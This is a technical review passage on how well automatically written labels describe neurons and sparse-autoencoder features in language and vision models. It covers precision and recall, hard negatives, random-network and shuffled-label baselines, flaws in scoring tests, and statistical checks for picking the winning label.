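Huang and colleagues used this combination to check the 300 labels mentioned earlier, a random sample of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated on it. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the label. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

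GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's labels do contain real information. But about a third of the words the labels covered did not activate the neurons, and the labels missed half of the words that did.

Some labelling mistakes are surprising. A neuron labelled as responding to the word "most" and to comparisons activated on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist". Another, labelled "color-related words", activated on violet and pink but not on magenta, and it also activated in a sentence about opening a bakery. A third, labelled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

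The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores, so among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score was not a sign of a better label. All the labels in the sample came from the top of the range, so this result is little evidence of how labels that scored 0.8 compare with labels that scored 0.2. OpenAI had claimed that a label with a score above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's *strongest* activations. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test that counted every activation above zero, however weak, which lowers recall.

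The low precision is harder to excuse, and an example from the paper shows how simulation can miss it. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test sentences contain "2000" and the other half contain "2001", the label's precision is 0.50. The simulation test uses the neuron's strongest passages, which all contain "2000", and five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random passages does. If none of them does, the simulator never predicts an activation for "2001", and the label can get a perfect score.

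Huang and colleagues also tested whether a concept might be spread over several neurons with similar labels. For each label, they trained a linear probe on the 16 neurons in the layer whose labels were closest in meaning. The average F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the improvement therefore came from training a probe on more neurons, and the labels helped little in choosing them.

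### The "don't stop" neuron

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give an example of a label that is too broad. The unit activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" gets a high simulation score. They call the unit a feature, but it seems to be a neuron from the 2023 study. In that study, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with finding "the 'don't stop' neuron" and with first noticing that labels were too broad.

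The label scores well for the same reason "year 2000 and 2001" does. The word "stop" occurs in all the passages with the strongest activations, so the label correctly predicts high activations there. The test would need a passage such as "the bus stop was empty" to expose the mistake, and a handful of random passages is unlikely to include one.

A label can also be too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "don't" has high precision but low recall. Simulation is better at catching this mistake because the passages that activate the feature most strongly probably include some with "won't stop", where the simulator would wrongly predict no activation.

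Gao and colleagues expect overly broad labels to become a bigger problem as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Measuring precision for that many features with GPT-4 as the simulator would be extremely expensive, so they tried a much cheaper kind of label, based on a method called Neuron to Graph. It doesn't use words. Each label is a set of short token patterns, which a program finds as follows:

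1. Take up to 16 random passages that activate the feature.
2. Shorten each one from the left, and keep the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation.
3. Replace the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank token. If the feature stays active, put a wildcard in that position.

For the "don't stop" neuron, the program should find "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not "stop" alone, since removing the word before "stop" would make the activation disappear. Searching text for such patterns takes very little computing power, so both precision and recall are practical to measure. In two examples from the paper, one feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The second feature's low scores may be due more to the method than to the feature, because token patterns can't express an idea such as sarcasm or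 a topic that writers describe in many different words.

The same measurements show that labels depend on how an SAE handles weak activations. Gao and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest few features on each token and set the rest to zero. The patterns had over 1.5 times as much recall for TopK features as for ordinary ones, and only slightly lower precision. The ordinary SAEs had more stray activations that no pattern covered.

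### Harder negative examples

Random text rarely shows that a label is too broad, so a better test deliberately includes hard negatives, which are inputs that the label might wrongly cover. For U, a passage about a calm river is a hard negative, and a recipe is an easy one.

Finding hard negatives for thousands of features requires a systematic method. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) looked for passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Features with similar directions often have related meanings, so these passages tend to be about something close to the feature's concept.

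They tested 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight language models. One model wrote a one-sentence label from examples across the feature's activation range. A different model used the label to predict whether the feature would activate on each of up to 50 activating passages and 50 inactive ones. The two models took turns as explainer and scorer. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the eight SAEs.

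| Explainer | Scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Both columns use the same labels, so the drop comes entirely from the choice of negatives. In the first row, the drop is about two fifths of the labels' advantage over guessing. The small difference between the two arrangements also disappears on hard negatives.

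Hard negatives can change which of two SAEs looks better. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing the direction in which activations vary most, focusing on the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral Small as the explainer, these features scored 0.59 in the ordinary SAE and 0.70 in the modified one on random negatives, but 0.63 and 0.62 on hard negatives. When the two models swapped roles, the modified SAE scored higher on both kinds of negatives, though by less on the hard ones.

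A score on hard negatives is more useful for choosing between labels for the same unit than for comparing results across studies, because it depends on how the researchers chose the hard negatives. It also does not measure how often a label is wrong in ordinary text, where hard negatives are rare.

### Checking every activation level

For a few concepts, a program can recognise every instance in a large body of text, so there is no need for a small sample. Anthropic's researchers did this for the Arabic script feature introduced earlier. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. This let the researchers estimate, for any piece of text s,

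log (P(s | Arabic script) ÷ P(s))

which is positive if the text is likelier in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. They then compared this measure with the feature's activation on 40 million tokens.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so the label's recall of 0.81 is about 600 times what it would be if the feature were unrelated to Arabic. The earlier breakdown by activation level showed that the exceptions are mostly weak activations. A test that used only the strongest examples would have missed nearly all of them, and a single average would not have shown that they are weak. Weak activations affect this model's predictions less, because a feature's effect is roughly proportional to its activation.

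The researchers also checked precision by looking for Arabic text on which the feature is inactive. It does not activate on the common prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually activates only on the second. The label "Arabic script" is therefore slightly too broad. The correlation between the feature's activation and the presence of Arabic script, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.74.

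In the examples where the feature missed "al-", another Arabic feature was active. Those passages would count as hard negatives in Delisle and Tan's test, and a scorer that correctly recognised the Arabic would lose points. That would be fair, because the label predicts activations that don't occur. But they don't occur because the SAE has divided Arabic script among several features, and "Arabic script" would still describe well what those features have in common.

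Even an exact program can be a poor substitute for the label. For a feature that activates on DNA sequences, the researchers used a similar program that identified DNA as strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Many of the weaker activations seemed to be on other text, but some of this text was DNA with spaces, punctuation or missing letters that the program missed. The program's narrow definition of DNA made the label's recall look lower than it was.

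Few labels can be checked this way. The researchers chose these features because their concepts are easy to define with a program, and they note that a program for a feature about fantasy games would be hard to write.

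## Can a high score be earned without a good label?

A label's score is meant to show how well the label describes something in a trained network. Researchers can check this by replacing the network, the sparse autoencoder or the label with a random one and scoring again. If the score barely changes, it didn't depend much on the part they replaced.

### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

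- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original token embeddings.

They also included a control in which labelling should fail. The model kept its trained weights, but every token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so two occurrences of "river" had unrelated vectors.

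Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

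Heap and colleagues list individual AUROCs for two randomly chosen features per layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Over layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the ten features average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model with the original embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to measure the gap between the trained and random models precisely, but they show that features from a network that can't predict text can still score well.

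The scores also didn't reflect the SAE's quality. In the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE far too small to reconstruct the activations well got label scores similar to a normal SAE's.

### Real but simple features

The labels can still be true despite these results. For example, in the random model with the original embeddings, one feature activated on the word "record". Its label described "record" as a document or an achievement and scored 0.97, which seems fair.

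A random network can have such a feature because it still gives "record" the same starting vector every time. Suppose a token's vector **x** combines a few components from a long list, so that **x** = D**z**, where the columns of D are the components and most entries of **z** are zero. A random layer that multiplies **x** by a matrix W produces W**x** = (WD)**z**. The directions have changed, but **z** is the same, so an SAE may still find the components. Real layers are also nonlinear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear networks seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes to strengthen it. The researchers leave open whether this is the main reason for the high scores. The control supports the general idea, since scores fell sharply when tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

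If this explanation is right, random networks should have features for single tokens but not for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring token entropy, which is how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. It is zero if a feature activates on only one token. Token entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random models. The "record" feature had an entropy of 0.001.

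In the random models, features that activated on many different tokens, and so had high entropy, usually had poor label scores. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. One feature in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64, activated on parts of celebrities' surnames, such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Its label, about segments of surnames, scored 0.90.

Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Language may be different because a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so a feature for that word looks meaningful even in a random model. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have its own token.

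A label can therefore be correct and score highly even if it describes something the network never learned. To find out what training has produced, researchers need to compare their results with those from a random network, or show that the feature does more than recognise a token.

But some high-scoring labels look wrong. Another feature of the random model has a label about the token "ol", which scored 0.93, yet the paper's five examples for that feature all contain "unted", in words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". The label might fit some weaker activations, or the scorer might have accepted any snippet with a marked word fragment, even the wrong one.

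### Random directions

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) included an untrained SAE in a comparison of SAEs for a trained network, Gemma 2 9B. Each of the untrained SAE's features was a random weighted sum of the layer's activations, with low values set to zero. Gemini Flash wrote labels for the features and simulated activations from them. The correlations between simulated and real activations were "markedly worse" than for trained SAEs, but their average was clearly above zero. The test was lenient because the simulator predicted activations on the same passages that the labels were based on. Some of the random SAE's score may have come from labels that described chance similarities between those passages.

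In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept some of the weights random, either in the encoder, which computes the features' activations, or in the decoder, which holds their directions. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and could turn by at most 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction).

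GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict which of 100 snippets activated the feature (half of them did). The average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted SAE and 0.90 for a fully trained one (the paper's abstract gives 0.87 and 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

That conclusion holds for the decoder directions. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost never within 37 degrees of a given target. Even with 73,728 features, the chance that at least one starts that close is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If the model represents a concept along a certain direction, the restricted SAE almost certainly can't match it, but its labels still score well.

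The result casts less doubt on the labels, because a label predicts when a feature activates. That depends on the encoder, which was free to learn in this version. When Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the encoder's directions random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Even these scores came from an easy test, since the inactive snippets were chosen at random.

They also compared trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a model of images and text, by looking at the images that activated each SAE's features. Some trained features in two layers had a clearer meaning than the random ones, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

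### Scoring without the label

Chen removed both the label and the text to see whether a simple rule could find the right answers from the way the test was built. His rules use only the positions of tokens, the marks on them, and the order of the passages.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also uses no label, but for a different purpose. A language model gets five texts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. Because the model can read the texts, success suggests that the other four have something in common. If a rule succeeds without the label or the text, that shows a flaw in the test.

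**The number of marks.** Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests on SAE features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 snippets that activate the feature and five that don't. The program chooses which tokens to mark as follows:

1. In each activating snippet, mark every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that snippet.
2. Count all the active tokens in the activating snippets, however weak, and take the average number per snippet, rounded up. Call this n.
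3. Mark n tokens in each inactive snippet.

Because n includes weakly active tokens, inactive passages get more marks on average than activating ones (3.6 compared with 1.9). Suppose the flood unit U is active on three tokens in every flood passage, but only "flooded" reaches the 30% threshold. Each flood passage will then have one mark, and each of the other passages will have three. Anyone who accepts every passage with one mark will get a perfect score without knowing that the test is about floods.

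Chen applied this counting rule to 1,001 stored tests covering 500 random features. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, versus 0.838 for the language models given the labels. The rule is right about every inactive snippet and wrong only about the 6% of activating snippets that have n marks, so its balanced accuracy is about ½ × (1 + 0.94), or 0.97.

The counting rule had an unfair advantage because Chen gave it n, which the program calculates from the real activations and a scorer doesn't know. A rule without n can accept any snippet that has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the same test. This rule scored 0.905. Chen had devised it after seeing the data, so he tested it again on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests for Gemma 2 2B, the rule with n scored 0.981, the rule without n 0.837 and the language models 0.794.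 With so few tests, the lead of the rule without n over the language models could be due to chance.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the scoring program. The reconstruction is probably right, because it reproduced the order of the snippets in all 2,030 stored tests he used.

A simulator can score well without a label by predicting activation from token position alone. Neuronpedia's snippets for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the highest activation, which is the ninth token in 91% of activating snippets across the 500 features. A rule that predicts activation only on the ninth token achieves an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Chen also tried Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On 49 features, Jev scored 0.48 with the labels, while the ninth-token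 rule scored about 0.72 without them.

In fuzzing too, a rule can score well using only position. A rule that accepts a snippet if its ninth token is marked scores 0.979. The score is this high partly because the program restarts its random number generator from the same point each time, so it marks the same few positions in the inactive snippets, and these almost never include the ninth. With properly random positions, the rule would score 0.880.

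Newer software from EleutherAI no longer centres the snippets by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in an inactive snippet and rarely marks that token in an activating one. So a rule that rejects every snippet with a mark there scores 0.978. Detection tests avoid these problems because they don't mark any tokens.

OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons lists the five passages with the strongest activations first, then the random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the others gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have exploited it, but the comparison shows that a simulator can score fairly well by telling strong passages from random ones, without predicting which words in them matter.

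| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Model's score with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | accept unless the snippet has n marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | accept if the ninth token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia's snippets, simulation | predict activation only on the ninth token | 0.72 | 0.48 (Jev) |
| OpenAI, simulation | predict activation throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

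A label deserves some credit for identifying the right passages, as Chen acknowledges. To separate this from identifying the right tokens, he splits the simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a simulator predicts a single value for each passage, η̂ is 1, the within-passage term is zero, and the score can't be higher than η. For OpenAI's neurons, η averaged 0.288, so a simulator that predicted only each passage's average activation, but did so perfectly, would have scored higher on average than GPT-4 did.

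### Did the scorers use these clues?

The success of the counting rule doesn't show that language models count marks. Similarly, if the right answer in a multiple-choice exam is always the longest one, a student can pass without knowing the subject, but many of the students who pass will know it.

Chen looked for signs that models judge snippets by the position or number of marked tokens. In the stored tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it relied partly on position. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only four points and could be due to chance. Neither model accepted activating snippets less often when they had the same number of marks as the inactive ones.

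Chen then removed the clues by giving each inactive snippet the marks of an activating snippet. The scores of the two rules for marks dropped to about 0.50, as expected, but Llama 3.1 70B's changed by only 0.001. Its scores therefore didn't depend on the clues. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so he used Gemma 3 27B, whose score rose by 0.028.

The clues could still matter if they made some features or SAEs look better than others. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. Matching the marks changed the difference between the two by only 0.004 when Llama was the scorer. However, Chen's version of the test didn't reproduce the published difference, because the smaller SAE scored slightly higher, by a margin that could be due to chance.

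Chen compared Jev's scores for individual features on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on new passages that didn't give away the position. The two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.73. The ranking on Neuronpedia's snippets was less closely correlated (0.51) with how well the ninth-token rule did on each feature. These results don't show that the clue distorted the ranking, but they don't rule it out either, because Chen couldn't establish how large a distortion the test would detect. When he planted an artificial position clue in half of the features, the test detected no distortion in 200 attempts, but the planted clue had hardly changed the ranking.

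Jev's average score fell from 0.48 on Neuronpedia's snippets to 0.33 on the new passages. A separate experiment suggests passage length is the main reason. Scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token passages than on 64-token ones, while centring the passages lowered them by 0.006. The size of a simulation score therefore means little unless the passages are comparable.

This evidence comes from a few scorers and mostly from one SAE, so it can't show whether published rankings of features or SAEs are right or wrong.

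### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels, so that each feature is tested with another feature's label, is a more direct way to check whether a scorer uses them. If the score stays the same, it doesn't depend on the labels. Detection passed this test, as described earlier, because Paulo and colleagues' scores fell almost to chance when the labels were shuffled.

Chen removed the position clue from a simulation test by building new passages. For each of 49 features, he cut five 64-token passages around places where the feature was active, with the highest activation at a random position, and added five random passages. The rule that always predicts activation on the middle token scored 0.003 on these. He had also tried joining four of Neuronpedia's snippets into one passage, but this didn't hide the position because the activations were still in the middle of each snippet. A rule that predicted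 activation at those four places scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476.

He also had to put a special token at the start of each text when recomputing the activations, because GPT-2's first token has an unusually large internal vector that can dominate the SAE's output. Adding the special token raised the median correlation between the recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's from 0.08 to 0.98.

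The table compares results on the new passages with results on OpenAI's data. The best rule for the new passages predicts activation at the same single position for every feature. That position was chosen after seeing the results, as the one that worked best over all the features.

| Scorer | Passages | Real label | Shuffled label | Best label-free rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | new, 49 features | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
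| Llama 3.1 8B | new, 49 features | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Jev | OpenAI's, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |

Both scorers, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B, use the labels. On the new passages, Jev scored higher with the real label for 46 of the 49 features. Most of its score, 0.285 of 0.331, came from predicting the right tokens within a passage. Jev also beat a rule that scored 0.171 by using the real activations to choose the best position for each feature. Llama did about as well as that rule.

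### Chen's criterion

Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about a label only if

score with the real label > S, and score with a shuffled label ≤ S

where S is the score of the best label-free rule on the same test items. The comparison with the real label rules out scores that anyone could get from the construction of the test. The comparison with the shuffled label guards against a scorer that does well by reading the text and ignoring the label, for instance by predicting activation on every unusual noun.

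Jev's result on the new passages meets the criterion, since its score with the real labels (0.331) is above S (0.015) and its score with shuffled labels (0.013) is below S. Llama's result strictly fails, because its score with shuffled labels is 0.004 above S. That difference is too small to mean much, so the criterion needs a margin of error. On OpenAI's data, Jev fails by more, because the rule based on passage order scored higher than Jev did with the real labels. Yet shuffling the labels cut Jev's score by more than 90%, so the labels clearly mattered. A score that fails the criterion may still come from a good label, but the size of the score doesn't prove that the label is good.

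The criterion also depends on which label-free rules the researchers have thought of. If a test contains clues that nobody has noticed, S will be too low. Chen therefore recommends removing the known clues as well. He advises researchers to cut passages at random positions, mark inactive snippets the same way as activating ones, and report the within-passage part of a simulation score.

Even on a test without such clues, a shuffled label is as weak a baseline as the random class names in CoSy's check, so a label for U as broad as "rivers" could still meet the criterion.

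## When does one label clearly beat its rivals?

To compare rival labels, researchers need the margin, which is the best label's lead in score over the next best. A high score does not guarantee a large margin. "Rivers in flood" has an IoU of 0.73 for U. If the candidates also include "flooded rivers" and "rivers that have burst their banks", the best label still scores about 0.73, but its margin is close to zero. If the only candidates are "rivers" and "water", "rivers" wins by 0.34 and looks like a good label, even though U is inactive on half of the passages that mention a river.

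Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, found a real neuron with a very strong link to one concept but no clear winner. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on records from an emergency department. The concepts were groups of diagnostic codes. For each neuron and concept, they calculated

surprisal = −ln (share of neurons with at least as strong a link to the concept)

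selectivity = surprisal for this concept ÷ sum of the neuron's surprisals for all concepts

One neuron had the strongest link to transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons, so its surprisal was the highest possible, 7.74. But it also had strong links to other concepts, with a selectivity of only 0.30, and it failed a significance test that corrected for the number of neurons and concepts (p = 1.00). A neuron for congenital malformations had a lower surprisal, 6.13, but a higher selectivity, 0.73, and it passed the same test (p = 0.000002).

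Selectivity compares a concept with all the others combined, so it can hide a tie for first place. If two concepts each account for half of a neuron's total, both have a selectivity of 0.5, and with 30 concepts, both would pass the test.

### Rescoring the winner

Best-of-k selection keeps the highest-scoring of k labels, and that label's score is usually too high because the selection favours labels that were lucky on the test inputs. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose an explainer writes 25 labels for a unit, each with a long-run accuracy of about 70%. On a test of 100 snippets, each score has a standard error of about 0.046. If the errors are independent, the best of the 25 labels will score about 0.79 on average, but the same label will score about 0.70 on 100 new snippets. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the labels are tested on the same snippets and their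 errors partly overlap.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is largest when many candidates are close to the best. If one label is far ahead, it is unlikely to have won by luck.

The simplest remedy is to choose the label on one set of inputs and score it on another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives each SAE feature the concept with the highest AUROC on the training data and reports the score on the test data. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of SAE features in protein models, finds every feature-concept pair with an F1 above 0.5 on validation data, then counts how many also exceed 0.5 on test data. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly recommend using separate data to write labels and to score them.

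Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for choosing the label. Zrnic and Fithian's alternative uses all the data both to choose the label and to score it, then widens the confidence interval around the winner's score. The widening accounts mainly for labels that scored close to the winner, so it shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

Rescoring only the winning label gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but estimating its margin over the runner-up fairly requires rescoring both. The runner-up may be the better label and have scored lower by chance.

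### How far from the best can the chosen label be?

Yan and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse the chosen label can be than the best candidate. Let s(c) be a label's true score, over all the inputs the unit might receive, and ŝ(c) its score on the probing dataset. Choose r large enough that, for any single label, the two differ by more than r with a probability of at most δ/|C|, where |C| is the number of candidates. The probability that this happens for *at least one* label is then at most |C| × δ/|C|, or δ. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within r of the true one. If ĉ is the chosen label and c\* is the best candidate, then

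s(ĉ) ≥ ŝ(ĉ) − r ≥ ŝ(c\*) − r ≥ s(c\*) − 2r

The middle step holds because ĉ had the highest measured score. The chosen label is therefore at most 2r worse than the best one.

For accuracy, r comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to be from its true value:

r = √(ln(2|C| ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and n = 10,000 inputs, ln(40,000) is 10.6, r is 0.023 and 2r is 0.046. 2r grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even the 12 billion labels that Mu and Andreas could form from up to three concepts would raise it only to 0.073. The calculation holds only if the candidates are fixed in advance, not written by an explainer that has seen the same inputs.

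For IoU, n is the number of inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 such inputs, 2r is 0.21, so a label with a measured IoU of 0.45 might be worse than one with a measured IoU of 0.30.

This is why rare concepts need more data. For each score of "rivers in flood", the table shows how many of U's 10,000 passages count towards it and the resulting value of 2r, assuming 1,000 candidates and rivals that cover about as many passages.

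| Score | Inputs that count | Number | 2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| IoU | unit active or concept present | 52 | 0.64 |
| Recall | unit active | 50 | 0.65 |
| Precision | concept present | 40 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | roughly those with the concept | 40 | 0.73 |

Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation where the unit was active on 5% of inputs but the concept was present in only 0.1%. AUROC and precision, which depend on the few inputs with the concept, had much larger errors than IoU and recall, which also use the inputs that activate the unit. Accuracy had the smallest errors.

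Accuracy is still a poor choice for rare concepts, because it barely separates the labels. The accuracy of "rivers in flood" is only 0.0036 higher than that of "rivers", and a researcher would need 1.6 million passages to get 2r below that difference. The labels' IoUs differ by 0.29, so about 52,000 passages would be enough with IoU.

In practice too, a neuron's label can depend on dataset size. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words, on datasets of 100 to 50,000 images. One neuron's label varied between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's between "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

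### Comparing two labels on the same inputs

The bound is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which chance raised one label's score and lowered its rival's. When both labels are tested on the same inputs, much of the chance variation affects both scores alike. A paired test uses only the inputs on which the labels make different predictions. Exactly one label is right on each of these inputs, and if the labels are equally accurate, each should be right about half the time.

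Suppose two labels disagree on 60 of 10,000 inputs, and one of them is right on 42 of those 60. If the labels were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.003, the same as for 60 tosses of a fair coin. Their accuracies differ by only 0.0024 (24 inputs in 10,000), too little for the general bound to separate them, since its 2r is 0.046.

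If the winner had 50 rivals, however, it would have 50 chances to beat one of them by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.001, so a p-value of 0.003 is not low enough. To meet the new threshold, the winner would have to be right on 44 of the 60 inputs. This correction is enough only if the winner was chosen on separate data. Otherwise, any of the 51 labels could have come out on top, so the correction has to cover all 1,275 pairs.

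For U, "rivers" and "rivers in flood" disagree on the 40 passages about rivers that aren't flooding. U is inactive on 38 of them, as "rivers in flood" predicts, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000000015. This would remain significant after any realistic correction for multiple comparisons. Adding "or knitting patterns" to the label is harder to justify. It changes the prediction on 12 passages and is right on ten of them, for a p-value of 0.04. With just two rivals, the corrected threshold would already be 0.025. The longer label has the higher IoU, 0.89 compared with 0.73, but a careful researcher would want to test more knitting patterns before accepting it.

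The coin-toss calculation works for accuracy. For IoU or correlation, researchers can resample the inputs many times, recalculate both labels' scores each time, and count how often their ranking reverses.

With many candidates, there is a way to avoid correcting for every rival. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, designed it for problems such as choosing among machine-learning models or medical treatments, but it also suits labels. It takes each candidate in turn:

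1. On one half of the inputs, find the candidate's strongest rival.
2. On the other half, test whether that rival is significantly better.
3. Discard the candidate if it is.

The labels that remain form a set of possible winners. The set contains the best label with a probability of about 95%. If several labels tie for best, it contains any given one of them with about that probability. The method tests each candidate only once, against a rival chosen on other data, so the probability doesn't depend on the number of candidates. The method applies to scores that are averages over inputs, such as accuracy, and the 95% is an approximation for large samples. For a rare unit, two labels may disagree on so few inputs that the approximation is poor.

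### Resampling the probing dataset

A researcher can also check how much the winning label depends on which inputs happened to be in the dataset. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that imitates new datasets by resampling an existing one. The procedure works with any labelling method:

1. Draw inputs at random from the probing dataset until the new sample is as large as the original. An input can be drawn more than once, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
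2. Run the labelling method on this sample and record the winning label.
3. Repeat until there are 100 winners.
4. Count how often each label won, and add labels to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Suppose "rivers in flood" wins 70 runs for U, "floods" wins 20, "rivers" wins 6 and "water" wins 4. The first two labels account for 90 runs, so the set must also include "rivers". The researcher would report three possible labels, with "rivers in flood" as the favourite.

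The network has to process each image only once for all 100 runs, which limits the extra computing time. For CLIP-Dissect with about 1,200 concepts, the runs added about 30% to the running time, but with 20,000 concepts they took longer than computing the activations.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to CLIP-Dissect and to Network Dissection, which compares where a unit activates with masks of each concept. The table shows the average share of runs that returned the most frequent label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

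| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label's share | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: top label's share | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

A single run of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 gives a neuron a label other than its most frequent one about a third of the time. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on this model because it uses location information. That can't be the whole explanation, since it was less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base. CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 were also more abstract, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". But it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding" for one neuron.

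### Does the set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right label, c\*. They assume that c\* is one of the candidates and that its true score is at least Δ higher than any other candidate's. From Δ they calculate p, an upper limit on the probability that a single run picks the wrong label. For accuracy, this works out as

p = 2|C| × exp(−nΔ² ÷ 2)

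With 1,000 candidate labels, 10,000 inputs and a lead of 0.046, p is 0.05. If the lead is 0.03, the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

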